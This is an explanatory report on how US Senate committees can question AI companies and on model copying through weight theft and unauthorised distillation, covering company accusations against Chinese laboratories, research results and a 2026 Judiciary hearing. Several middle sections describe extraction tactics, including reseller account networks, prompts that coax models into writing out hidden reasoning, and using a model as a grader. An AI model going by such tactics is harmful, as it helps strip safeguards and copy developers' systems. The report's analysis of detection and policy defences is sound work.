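# How the US Senate has questioned AI companies about security and the copying of their models

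## What Senate committees can do, and how an AI model is copied

In 2026, US senators pressed the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, about security. They asked about espionage against the companies and about Chinese laboratories that, according to the companies, train their models on the answers of American models. They also asked about AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) that had broken into other firms' systems during tests. Senators wrote letters, held hearings, opened an investigation, and drafted bills to sanction foreign entities that copy AI models and to let AI companies share information about threats.

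How much information a senator can get from a company depends on the tool used and the committee backing the request. An AI model can be copied by stealing its files or by training another model on its answers, and a defence against one does little against the other.

### From a letter to a subpoena

Any senator can write to a company with questions, but the company has no legal duty to answer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook by Congress's research staff for members and their aides, members may investigate on their own initiative but generally cannot compel cooperation without the support of a committee or the whole chamber. Companies often reply anyway, because a published letter attracts press attention and the senator who wrote it may later vote on matters that affect them. A single senator can also delay Senate business,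 because the rules allow unlimited debate on most matters until a supermajority votes to end it, but this does not give the senator a right to see a company's documents.

A committee's request carries more weight, mainly because the committee may later compel an answer. Most congressional investigation happens at this stage, through staff calls, briefings and documents handed over voluntarily. A company that declines to answer doesn't face the penalty for lying, which is a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. That federal penalty applies to knowingly false statements in an investigation under a committee's authority, even if they are unsworn.

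Committees can question witnesses publicly at hearings. Senate rules let a committee take testimony with only one senator present, so a chair can go ahead even when colleagues show little interest. The chair's opening statement has a legal use as well as a political one because it helps define the subject of the inquiry, and therefore which questions a witness must treat as pertinent. Witnesses may refuse to incriminate themselves, but they have no right to cross-examine others or present their own evidence. An executive can decline an invitation to testify if no subpoena backs it. Several committees, including Homeland Security and Commerce, can also take depositions, which are sworn private interviews that staff can often conduct without senators present.

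A subpoena is an order to testify or produce documents, and its recipient must comply unless a valid privilege or other legal ground excuses the refusal. The Senate has given the power to issue subpoenas to its committees and subcommittees, but not to individual members. Each committee sets its own procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*, the chair of a Senate committee can usually issue a subpoena with the agreement of the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. If the ranking member does not agree, most committees can authorise a subpoena by majority vote.

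The minority party cannot compel anyone because it has neither the committee chairs nor the votes. Its ranking member on a committee can usually do no more than withhold consent and force a vote. Republicans hold the majority in the 119th Congress (2025–2026), so a Democratic senator who wants an AI company's internal records needs either the company's voluntary cooperation or a Republican chair's support. A statute lets any five members of the Homeland Security committee request information from a federal agency on matters within the committee's jurisdiction. The statute does not cover private companies, and the courts have never settled whether the members can enforce it.

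A company that receives a subpoena generally cannot ask a court to cancel it in advance. It has to refuse to comply, wait for the Senate to act, and then raise its objections. The Senate has two working remedies. It can certify the refusal to a federal prosecutor under an 1857 criminal statute, and a conviction carries a fine and up to a year in prison. But the executive branch claims discretion over whether to prosecute, and a conviction punishes the witness without necessarily producing the documents. The Senate can also pass a resolution to bring a civil suit, in which its lawyers ask the federal district court in Washington to order compliance. Defying that order is contempt of court.

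The civil route suits inquiries into companies well because its statute excludes suits against executive officials who assert a governmental privilege, a defence that private firms do not have. The Senate used it in 2016 against Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the classified-advertising site Backpage, and in the following decade approved a suit against the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a hospital operator. Both remedies depend in practice on a vote of the full Senate, another step that the minority does not control. In principle, either chamber can also have its sergeant at arms arrest a defiant witness, though Congressional Research Service staff find no sign that either has done so since the 1930s.

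### Which committee has which part of the subject

A committee can compel answers only on matters within its jurisdiction. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court sided with the secretary of a bookselling organisation who had defied a House committee. The House had told the committee to study "lobbying activities", which the Court took to mean direct approaches to Congress. The secretary had tried only to influence public opinion. An AI company could raise the same kind of objection to a subpoena, so whether it must answer may depend on which committee issued it.

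No Senate committee is devoted to AI. Rule XXV of the *Standing Rules of the Senate* divides committee work under older headings. The table lists the relevant headings alongside the subpoena procedures that the law firm Covington & Burling collected in *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025).

| Committee | Subjects that touch AI companies | Who can authorise a subpoena |
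|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | Espionage; patents and copyrights; antitrust | The chair with the ranking member's agreement, or a committee vote |
| Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Export controls; in practice, much sanctions legislation | The chair with the ranking member's agreement, or a majority vote |
| Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Technology policy; standards and measurement; interstate commerce | The chair, unless the ranking member objects within 72 hours; after an objection, a committee vote |
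| Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Efficiency of federal agencies; the Department of Homeland Security | The chair alone, normally after 72 hours' notice to the ranking member |
| Armed Services | The Defense Department; military research and development | A majority of the committee's members |
| Select Committee on Intelligence | The intelligence agencies | The committee; the chair, vice chair or a designated member then issues it |

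The Commerce Committee has jurisdiction over "standards and measurement," which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's in-house body for testing AI models. General rules for AI products also tend to go to this committee. Its subpoena procedure gives the minority an unusual veto. After an objection, the committee can vote on a subpoena only if the quorum includes at least one minority member, so the minority can block it by staying away. In June 2025, the law firm Covington reported that the committee had still not adopted rules for the new Congress, and attributed the delay to disagreement over chairman Ted Cruz's attempt to gain the power to issue subpoenas alone.

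In March 2026, the Homeland Security Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations were the only Senate panels whose chairs could issue a subpoena without the ranking member's consent. The committee's jurisdiction is also hard to define because it rests on three separate texts: Rule XXV, a Senate resolution from the 108th Congress and the committee's own funding resolution. The committee reprints them in *Full Committee and Subcommittee Jurisdictions for the 119th Congress*. The Intelligence Committee gets its powers from a 1976 resolution and does much of its work on foreign hacking in private.

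### How a bill becomes law, and why sponsors want the defence bill

Legislation is the strongest of these tools because it binds even companies and agencies that never received a letter, but it is also the slowest. A new bill goes to a committee based on its subject. Oleszek notes in *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* that the headings of Rule XXV describe broad policy areas, so more than one committee may claim different aspects of the same matter. A senator who wants to stop the copying of AI models can write an espionage bill, a sanctions bill or a technology bill, and the choice helps determine which committee chair receives it.

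The committee may hold a hearing on a bill, amend it and vote to send it to the full Senate. A majority of the committee's members must be present for that vote, which most bills never reach. On the floor, a contested bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and then a simple majority to pass. The House must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Bills that have not become law when a Congress ends expire, and the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027.

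Sponsors therefore look for a larger bill that is sure to advance. They usually choose the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the Defense Department and authorises its spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, leaders set aside floor time for it, and presidents seldom veto it. A senator can try to add a measure while the Armed Services Committee is writing the bill, when the full Senate debates it, or during the final negotiation between the two chambers. Negotiators drop many additions at that last stage, often because the leaders of the committee responsible for the subject oppose them, so a provision in one chamber's version is still only a proposal.

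### The Entity List and emergency sanctions

Proposals to punish foreign copiers rely on two tools that the executive branch already has. One is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, which the department usually refuses. To add a party, officials need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has taken part in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article that urges action against three Chinese laboratories, describes this as a fairly low bar. It cites the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which was listed in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation.

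A listing is meant to cut a laboratory off from American chips. It does much less to stop the laboratory from renting computing power, as Chinese firms have done through cloud intermediaries and data centres in Southeast Asia. It also cannot retrieve answers the laboratory has already collected. Some technology companies have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. The Commerce Department wrote a rule to extend restrictions automatically to firms at least half owned by listed parties, but suspended it until November 2026 under a trade truce with China.

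The other instrument is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, he can use the act to block a foreign party's property and dealings. Full blocking freezes any property the target holds within US jurisdiction and bars Americans from doing business with it. The Treasury also applies these restrictions to companies in which the target owns at least half. An article in Just Security proposes starting with milder measures: first a ban on American cloud firms renting training capacity to listed laboratories, then sanctions on individual engineers and on the resellers who supply them with accounts. The article acknowledges that China could retaliate with export controls on critical minerals. The president can use both instruments without a new law, so a bill would mainly add duties, such as requiring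 officials to investigate, report to Congress or impose a penalty once they have made a finding.

### Stealing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, stored as large files. Anyone who has a copy can run the model. Weight theft means taking those files, either by breaking into the systems that store them or through an insider with access. This concern applies to closed models, which developers offer only as a service, and not to open-weight models, whose developers have already published the files.

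A successful thief has the model with all its abilities and can run it on hardware that the developer cannot monitor or switch off. The thief can also train it further, which can make it stop refusing dangerous requests. The theft resembles other industrial espionage and does not involve the developer's dealings with its customers. The defences are also similar to those against other espionage: limiting access to the files to a few people, vetting those people, using encryption, and limiting how much data can leave the network.

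### Training on the answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which doesn't require breaking into anyone's systems. Developers routinely do it lawfully, usually to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, three researchers at Google. They built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, and *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a thesis from the same year, describes the two methods as similar in principle.

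A very large model, or the average of several models, predicts better than a small one but takes a lot of computation to run for many users. In 2015, Hinton and his colleagues addressed this by training a small model to imitate the large one's whole output. An image classifier gives a probability to every label it knows, while ordinary training uses only the correct label. The probabilities of the wrong labels also reflect how the large model generalises. For example, a classifier will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot.

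Because such probabilities are tiny, the method first enlarges them. The model computes a score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities q:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The "temperature", T, is normally 1. Suppose three labels have scores of 10, 5 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%, and a small student model would learn almost nothing from the last two. At T = 5 they become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%, in the same order but large enough to learn from. The student trains on these "soft targets" at the same temperature. Where the true labels are available, it also trains on them, with a lower weight. After training, it runs at T = 1.

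On a standard test of handwritten digits, the big network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when trained with soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected one setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. In speech recognition, a single distilled model kept more than 80% of the improvement in accuracy achieved by averaging ten models.

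Someone who copies a closed chat model usually has only its finished text to train on. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, but it then picks one and continues, and the copier trains on the chosen words as if each were the only right one. These are "hard targets". Hinton and colleagues found that soft targets, which include the probabilities of the alternatives, can carry much more information per example. A long answer makes up part of the difference because it contains hundreds of hard targets, and if it sets out its reasoning, the student model trains on the method as well as the result. Training on text also works when the two models have different vocabularies or designs.

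The copier first picks an ability, such as writing software, and produces thousands of prompts that exercise it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying and describes prompts that looked harmless one at a time. One was a request for data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variants of it tens of thousands of times.

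Next, the copier collects the answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the laboratories used commercial resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The copier then filters the answers. It can discard refusals and duplicates, run code to see whether it works, and check mathematical answers against known solutions. Finally, the copier fine-tunes the student, which means training it further on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers. This adjusts the student's weights to make each word of the recorded answer more probable, given the prompt and the words before it.

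Anthropic says that in some of the reported traffic, the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria rather than write them. The copier's own model writes the answers, and training reinforces the answers that the stronger model scores highly.

The copy only approximates the original model, and outsiders have difficulty measuring how closely. Just Security notes that how much a copier gains probably varies with the ability being copied and the copier's skill in using the data. A student model trained on a narrow set of useful answers may learn the ability without the safeguard of refusing harmful requests. This is one of Anthropic's main arguments for government action, and it also suits the company's commercial interest.

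Unauthorised distillation differs from ordinary distillation in that the model's provider has not permitted it. It breaks the provider's terms of service, and whether it also breaks a law is disputed. The companies and several bills call it a "distillation attack" or "model extraction attack", although the copier accesses the model the same way a paying customer does.

Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, because a developer could vet every employee and encrypt every file and still sell the model's answers to a copier. The defences against distillation instead restrict customers' access to the model, and each has a known weakness. Account checks try to identify customers, but resellers replace banned accounts with new ones. Rate limits cap how much one account can ask, but a cap tight enough to stop copiers would also hurt ordinary customers. Anthropic counted over 16 million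 exchanges across about 24,000 copiers' accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could also reach.

Developers can also hide the reasoning, the long working text that many models produce before they answer, and show the customer only a summary or the conclusion. This removes the most useful training material. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek tried to get around this kind of gap by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Anthropic has built software to detect such requests and to look for coordinated activity across many accounts. But each company sees only the traffic on its own service, and a reseller may draw on several developers' models. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities.

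## The companies' reports of copying by Chinese laboratories

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic separately described how outsiders had collected their models' answers to train other models. In June, Anthropic reported a larger case to two senators, saying that operators linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba had queried Claude almost 29 million times. Only the companies can see the traffic on their own services, so nearly all the public evidence of unauthorised distillation comes from them.

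### OpenAI's memo and Google's report

OpenAI's complaint dates from January 2025, when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek reported very low training costs, which shook markets and raised doubts that American limits on chip exports were working. OpenAI and Microsoft offered another explanation, that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after the release, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

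In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models. The committee investigates but does not write laws. The News, a Pakistani newspaper that carried Reuters' account, quotes OpenAI as saying that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically for distillation, and called this an effort to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, adds that OpenAI made the memo public and also accused DeepSeek of using unauthorised resellers.

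These claims about what particular people did would be serious if true, but an outsider cannot tell from them how many answers DeepSeek collected or which of its models it trained on those answers.

On the same day, the Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini models. The prompts instructed Gemini to keep its "thinking content" in the same language as the user's question, which was a way of getting it to write out its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

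Google did not name a Chinese laboratory. It attributed the copying attempts it had seen to "researchers and private sector companies globally", and said that in 2025 it had not observed any direct attack on its frontier models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. But in written testimony for a House hearing on 16 April, Yusuf Mahmood said that all the major American AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of such copying attempts, citing this same report in a footnote. Google's findings support the narrower claim that copying models through their answers is common and that Google can detect some of it.

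### How Anthropic traced three laboratories

Anthropic's post of 23 February has much more detail. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of the 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts already described, and explained how Anthropic had linked each campaign to a company. Anthropic first picked out the repetitive, high-volume traffic, then compared internet addresses, the technical data attached to each request and the infrastructure the accounts shared to work out who was behind it. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in all three attributions.

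DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. Some requests asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks the purpose was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. A Chinese developer preparing training data would be far more likely than an ordinary customer to make such requests.

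Anthropic traced a copying campaign to Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, through request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot had used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Moonshot later turned to extracting and reconstructing Claude's reasoning.

The MiniMax case is the most persuasive because Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running. Anthropic could compare the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans, then watch MiniMax release the model it had been training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Engineers who simply liked using Claude might also have switched quickly, but it is harder to explain that way why the traffic matched the product plans.

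That alternative deserves some weight in the other two cases, because programmers use Claude to write software and a Chinese programmer who wants it has to go through a reseller. Tracing requests to a laboratory's staff identifies the customer, but it does not show whether the answers went into a training set or into the company's own code. Anthropic says the volume and structure of the prompts were unlike normal use. The requests to grade answers or to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer do point to training, but outsiders cannot check how much of the traffic consisted of such requests. Anthropic says it published the account to make the evidence available, but the post reproduces only one approximate prompt and no logs.

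Anthropic also said its checks had been weak in its programmes for education, security research and startups, which the copiers most often used to set up accounts. It has since tightened verification for all these programmes.

### The June letter about Alibaba

Anthropic made its next accusation, against Alibaba, in a letter dated 10 June 2026 to Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, and Elizabeth Warren, its ranking member, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* attributes the letter to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* says the company told White House officials as well as senators. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic sent the same claims to the White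 House separately. The letter became public about two weeks later, after Bloomberg obtained a copy.

Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with its models through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. It said the operators had concentrated on software engineering, reasoning by agents and long tasks. Anthropic called it the largest such campaign it knew of against its models, and complained that Alibaba had continued after a White House memorandum in April warned foreign companies about the practice. It also told the senators that distillation could speed up China's progress towards the abilities of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

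In the letter, Anthropic asked Congress to make it easier for American laboratories to share information about threats, close the loopholes through which Chinese laboratories obtain advanced American chips, and penalise the laboratories responsible for distillation. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes these requests. Anthropic made the first request because it believes antitrust rules make it harder for American laboratories to share such information.

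The Banking Committee, which handles export controls, held a hearing on AI the next day. Warren and other members called there for a committee vote on a bipartisan bill to keep advanced chips from reaching China, according to *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), a statement from the committee's Democratic side. Anthropic's second request therefore reached senators who were already pressing for something similar. The Pentagon had also added Alibaba to a list of Chinese military companies on 8 June.

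### What the numbers amount to

Alibaba's accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each, compared with about 670 in the February campaigns. Over the 45-day campaign, they averaged 640,000 exchanges a day in total, but only about 26 per account.

The companies have not said what the copiers paid. A rough estimate assumes that each answer ran to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and that the copier paid $15 per million output tokens, Anthropic's list price in early 2026 for Claude Sonnet, its mid-range model. Sixteen million exchanges would then produce 32 billion tokens and cost about $480,000. The table applies the same assumptions to each laboratory, using the minimum number of exchanges that Anthropic reported.

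| Laboratory | Exchanges, at least | What the requests concentrated on | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | $4,500 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | $102,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools | $390,000 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning by agents, long tasks | $864,000 |

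The true figures could be several times higher or somewhat lower. If answers were 10,000 tokens long, which is plausible for long programming tasks, the $480,000 would rise to $2.4 million, and the larger Claude Opus models cost more per token. The estimate also leaves out the charge for reading prompts, which is lower per token but adds up when an agent sends whole files of code. However, resellers may have paid less by getting discounts or free credits through the startup and education programmes.

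Even the higher figure is small beside the cost of developing a frontier model. According to Music Business Worldwide, OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, which dates from 2023. This gap is why the companies describe the practice as a subsidy, and why a copier can afford to lose accounts and start again. It is much less useful for estimating the companies' losses. Anthropic told the senators that the practice turned "hundreds of billions of dollars" of American investment into a subsidy for rivals, but that sum pays for data centres, salaries and research that no one can copy by querying a chatbot. American officials have put the cost to Silicon Valley at billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg. A loss on that scale would have to come from customers who switch to cheaper Chinese models but would have stayed if those models had been a little worse.

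It is also surprising that DeepSeek, the company American politicians mention most, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges in the February post, while MiniMax accounts for nearly 80%. DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI, or chosen its questions better. But its 150,000 exchanges with Claude can explain much of its standing only if a small number of answers can greatly improve a model.

### How much a student model learns

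Experiments from 2025 suggest that, under certain conditions, training on a small number of another model's answers can greatly improve a model. In one of the best known, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 worked examples and fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on them, with no further training. It then tested the models on the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school pupils. R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 problems on a single attempt, and a fine-tuned model with 32 billion weights, built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, solved 72.6%. For a model of that size, copying worked considerably better than reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error. A Qwen model of the same size trained that way solved only 47.0%.

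Muennighoff and colleagues used far less data in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). They chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality, collected reasoning and answers from a Google Gemini model, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on them. The training took 26 minutes on 16 advanced chips. The Qwen model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer. The competition has only 30 problems a year, each worth more than three percentage points, so the scores are imprecise, but the gain is still large. A thousand examples are probably too few to teach a model that much mathematics. More likely, it already had most of the knowledge and learnt to use it by reasoning at length.

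If so, the student's earlier training limits what it can gain. In DeepSeek's experiment, the smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 28.9% of the AIME problems after training on the same examples. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models of up to about 3 billion weights did not consistently benefit from long reasoning or stronger teachers, and often did better with shorter, simpler examples. An older study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023), found that students picked up ChatGPT's confident style well enough to impress human raters, but closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied answers did not cover.

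Distillation works best for laboratories that build large and capable models of their own, as the ones Anthropic accused do. But they worked under worse conditions than DeepSeek's researchers did, because users cannot get the full reasoning of Claude and its competitors on request. The experiments also used a school mathematics competition, where an answer is either right or wrong. Much of the reported copying was aimed at agents that work for hours with software tools, and the results may not carry over to them.

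These findings also weaken one of Anthropic's arguments for export controls on chips. Anthropic wrote in February that large-scale extraction needs advanced chips, so distillation strengthens the case for the controls. But a copier can collect the answers without any chips of its own and needs few to fine-tune a model on them, because 32 billion tokens is tiny next to the trillions used to pretrain a large model. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning with Claude as the grader, which Anthropic says DeepSeek tried, because the student model needs computing power to generate a great many attempts.

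### How far the Chinese models trail

Chinese models trail American ones, as they would if copying were the main source of Chinese progress. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. TechInformed reported that by February, all three laboratories that Anthropic had just accused ranked among the top 15 on the performance table of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

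A lag of that size is consistent with the companies' account but doesn't confirm it. A copier has to wait for the American release, collect the model's answers, and then train and test its own model. MiniMax needed a day to redirect its requests, and Alibaba collected answers for about six weeks, so these steps could easily fit within seven months. But a laboratory with fewer chips that read the published research and hired well could also be some months behind without copying.

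### Replies, interests and the September advisory

The accused companies have said very little. None of the three laboratories named in Anthropic's February post had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba did not immediately answer about the June letter, though it went to court in California on 23 June to challenge the Pentagon's listing. The fullest reply on record came from DeepSeek in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. In the accompanying material, DeepSeek stated that it had not deliberately trained on answers from OpenAI's models, although the web pages it had collected contained some. This statement does not cover Claude or anything that happened in 2026.

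PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy had dismissed the White House's April accusation as "pure slander". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that Americans wanted to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is common, but the companies object to competitors copying their models through false accounts, and Tian did not say in his reply whether that had happened.

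The American companies have a good deal to gain from being believed. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, noted that the Alibaba accusation could make Anthropic more attractive to investors before a share listing that might value it at $1 trillion. If Chinese rivals are cheap because they copy, investors have less reason to fear that those rivals can out-innovate Anthropic. Anthropic has also been accused of copying. Fortune (2026) mentioned its February claims alongside the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors over pirated books. Music publishers are seeking more than $3 billion from it over song lyrics, a claim it contests on fair use grounds. Anthropic's interest in being believed doesn't make its traffic figures false, and a company preparing to sell shares would take a legal risk by inventing them. That interest matters more when Anthropic goes beyond what it saw on its own service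 and explains why Chinese models are good.

By September, Anthropic had widened its claims. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered cases the company had disrupted up to August, and a Reuters report carried by WDEZ, an American radio station, counted seven Chinese laboratories, including the phone maker Xiaomi. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described which American models each had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies said the six had extracted "billions of tokens" since late 2024, which is consistent with the rough estimate above. They also judged that the Chinese government was probably aware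 of the extraction, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

The advisory is the best outside support for the companies' reports, because intelligence agencies can draw on sources that companies lack. It is not fully independent, because the records of what each user asked Claude or ChatGPT still belong to the companies.

The agencies claimed more than the traffic alone could support. Caixin Global (2026) quotes them as calling distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, had judged it unlikely to be even the primary factor. The experiments of 2025 fit her view somewhat better, because the student models that gained most were already strong, and distillation does not explain how they became strong.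 To settle the question, someone would have to train one of these Chinese models with and without the American models' answers, and only the laboratories have the data to do that.

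## The Judiciary Committee's April 2026 hearing and the letters to nine companies

The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on Chinese theft of American technology on 22 April 2026, two months after the companies first reported copying of their models. A week later its chair, Chuck Grassley of Iowa, and Jim Banks of Indiana, both Republicans, sent nine AI companies identical letters about Chinese espionage. The letters asked about theft of model weights and about the employees who could take them. None of the nine questions was about distillation, although it had come up at the hearing.

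### Toner on what a laboratory has to protect

The full committee held the hearing, titled "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation". The official hearing page, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Stealth Stealing* (2026), lists three witnesses: Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Tom Lyons, co-founder of the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage; and Mark Cohen, a specialist in Chinese intellectual property at the Asia Society. No AI company sent a witness, although Toner had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Thom Tillis of North Carolina presided in place of Grassley, who submitted a written statement.

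In her written testimony, Toner divided a laboratory's secrets into four groups. The most valuable are the weights of its models. A leading model's weights probably fill several terabytes, so they are awkward but not impossible to smuggle out. The second group is algorithmic secrets, the methods and know-how behind a model. One of these may fit into a single sentence, and researchers carry them in their heads when they change jobs. Training data is the third group and the only one that distillation does much to expose, because a copier can use a model's answers to recreate some of its training data. The last is hardware, especially chip designs, which are of limited use to a thief without access to the most advanced factories.

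Toner cited a recent theft in every category except model weights, and none of these thefts involved distillation. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had taken large volumes of confidential material while working at Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. He was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Two weeks before the hearing, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories.

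Toner accepted that Chinese companies were distilling American models, and classed the practice with other misuse of AI services, such as running scams. A developer has to balance preventing misuse against keeping its products easy to use, because a filter that catches more copiers will also flag more legitimate activity. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and that a detector catches 95% of copiers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 95 copiers and about 1,000 honest customers. The developer could suspend them all and lose business, or check each one while the copying continued. Detection is harder still because academic researchers often distil commercial models for their own studies, which the industry largely regards as legitimate.

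Toner therefore advised Congress against measures aimed only at distillation, which might restrict how American companies sell their products or divert staff and money from detecting Chinese use of American models for cyberattacks. She preferred steps that would help against several threats at once. The government could share more intelligence with the companies, and the Justice Department could speed up security clearances for their staff. The department could also state that companies may coordinate their defences without breaching antitrust law. Companies already exchanged some information under a 2015 cybersecurity law, but Toner had gathered from private conversations that their lawyers advised them to limit these exchanges. At the hearing she called antitrust guidance the best immediate tool against distillation, according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary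 Hearing* (2026).

Toner also wanted the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies were coordinating their distillation, with or without their government's help. The agencies partly answered that question in their September advisory, where they judged that Beijing probably knew about the distillation.

She testified that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about the risks of their models. She argued that the secrets a competitor would want overlap very little with the results of safety tests, the goals a developer trains its model to pursue, and how much AI is automating the company's own research. Companies already store this information on systems that spies may be able to reach, so disclosing it securely to the government adds less risk than it might seem. She endorsed Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act,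 which would protect employees who report dangers that are not illegal. She added that, even without a new law, Congress could ask companies whether they were keeping their voluntary promises on security.

### Lyons and Cohen on the remedies

Lyons, who spent his career at the CIA, thinks the United States punishes individual thieves while leaving alone the companies that profit from them. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) described the theft of source code from American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company. In 2011, its largest customer, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel, recruited an American Superconductor employee to hand over the code. American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value. An American court fined Sinovel $59 million, and Sinovel went on making turbines with the stolen software. In Ding's case, Lyons was most struck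 that Ding had advertised Google's chip designs to Chinese investors as his own company's advantage.

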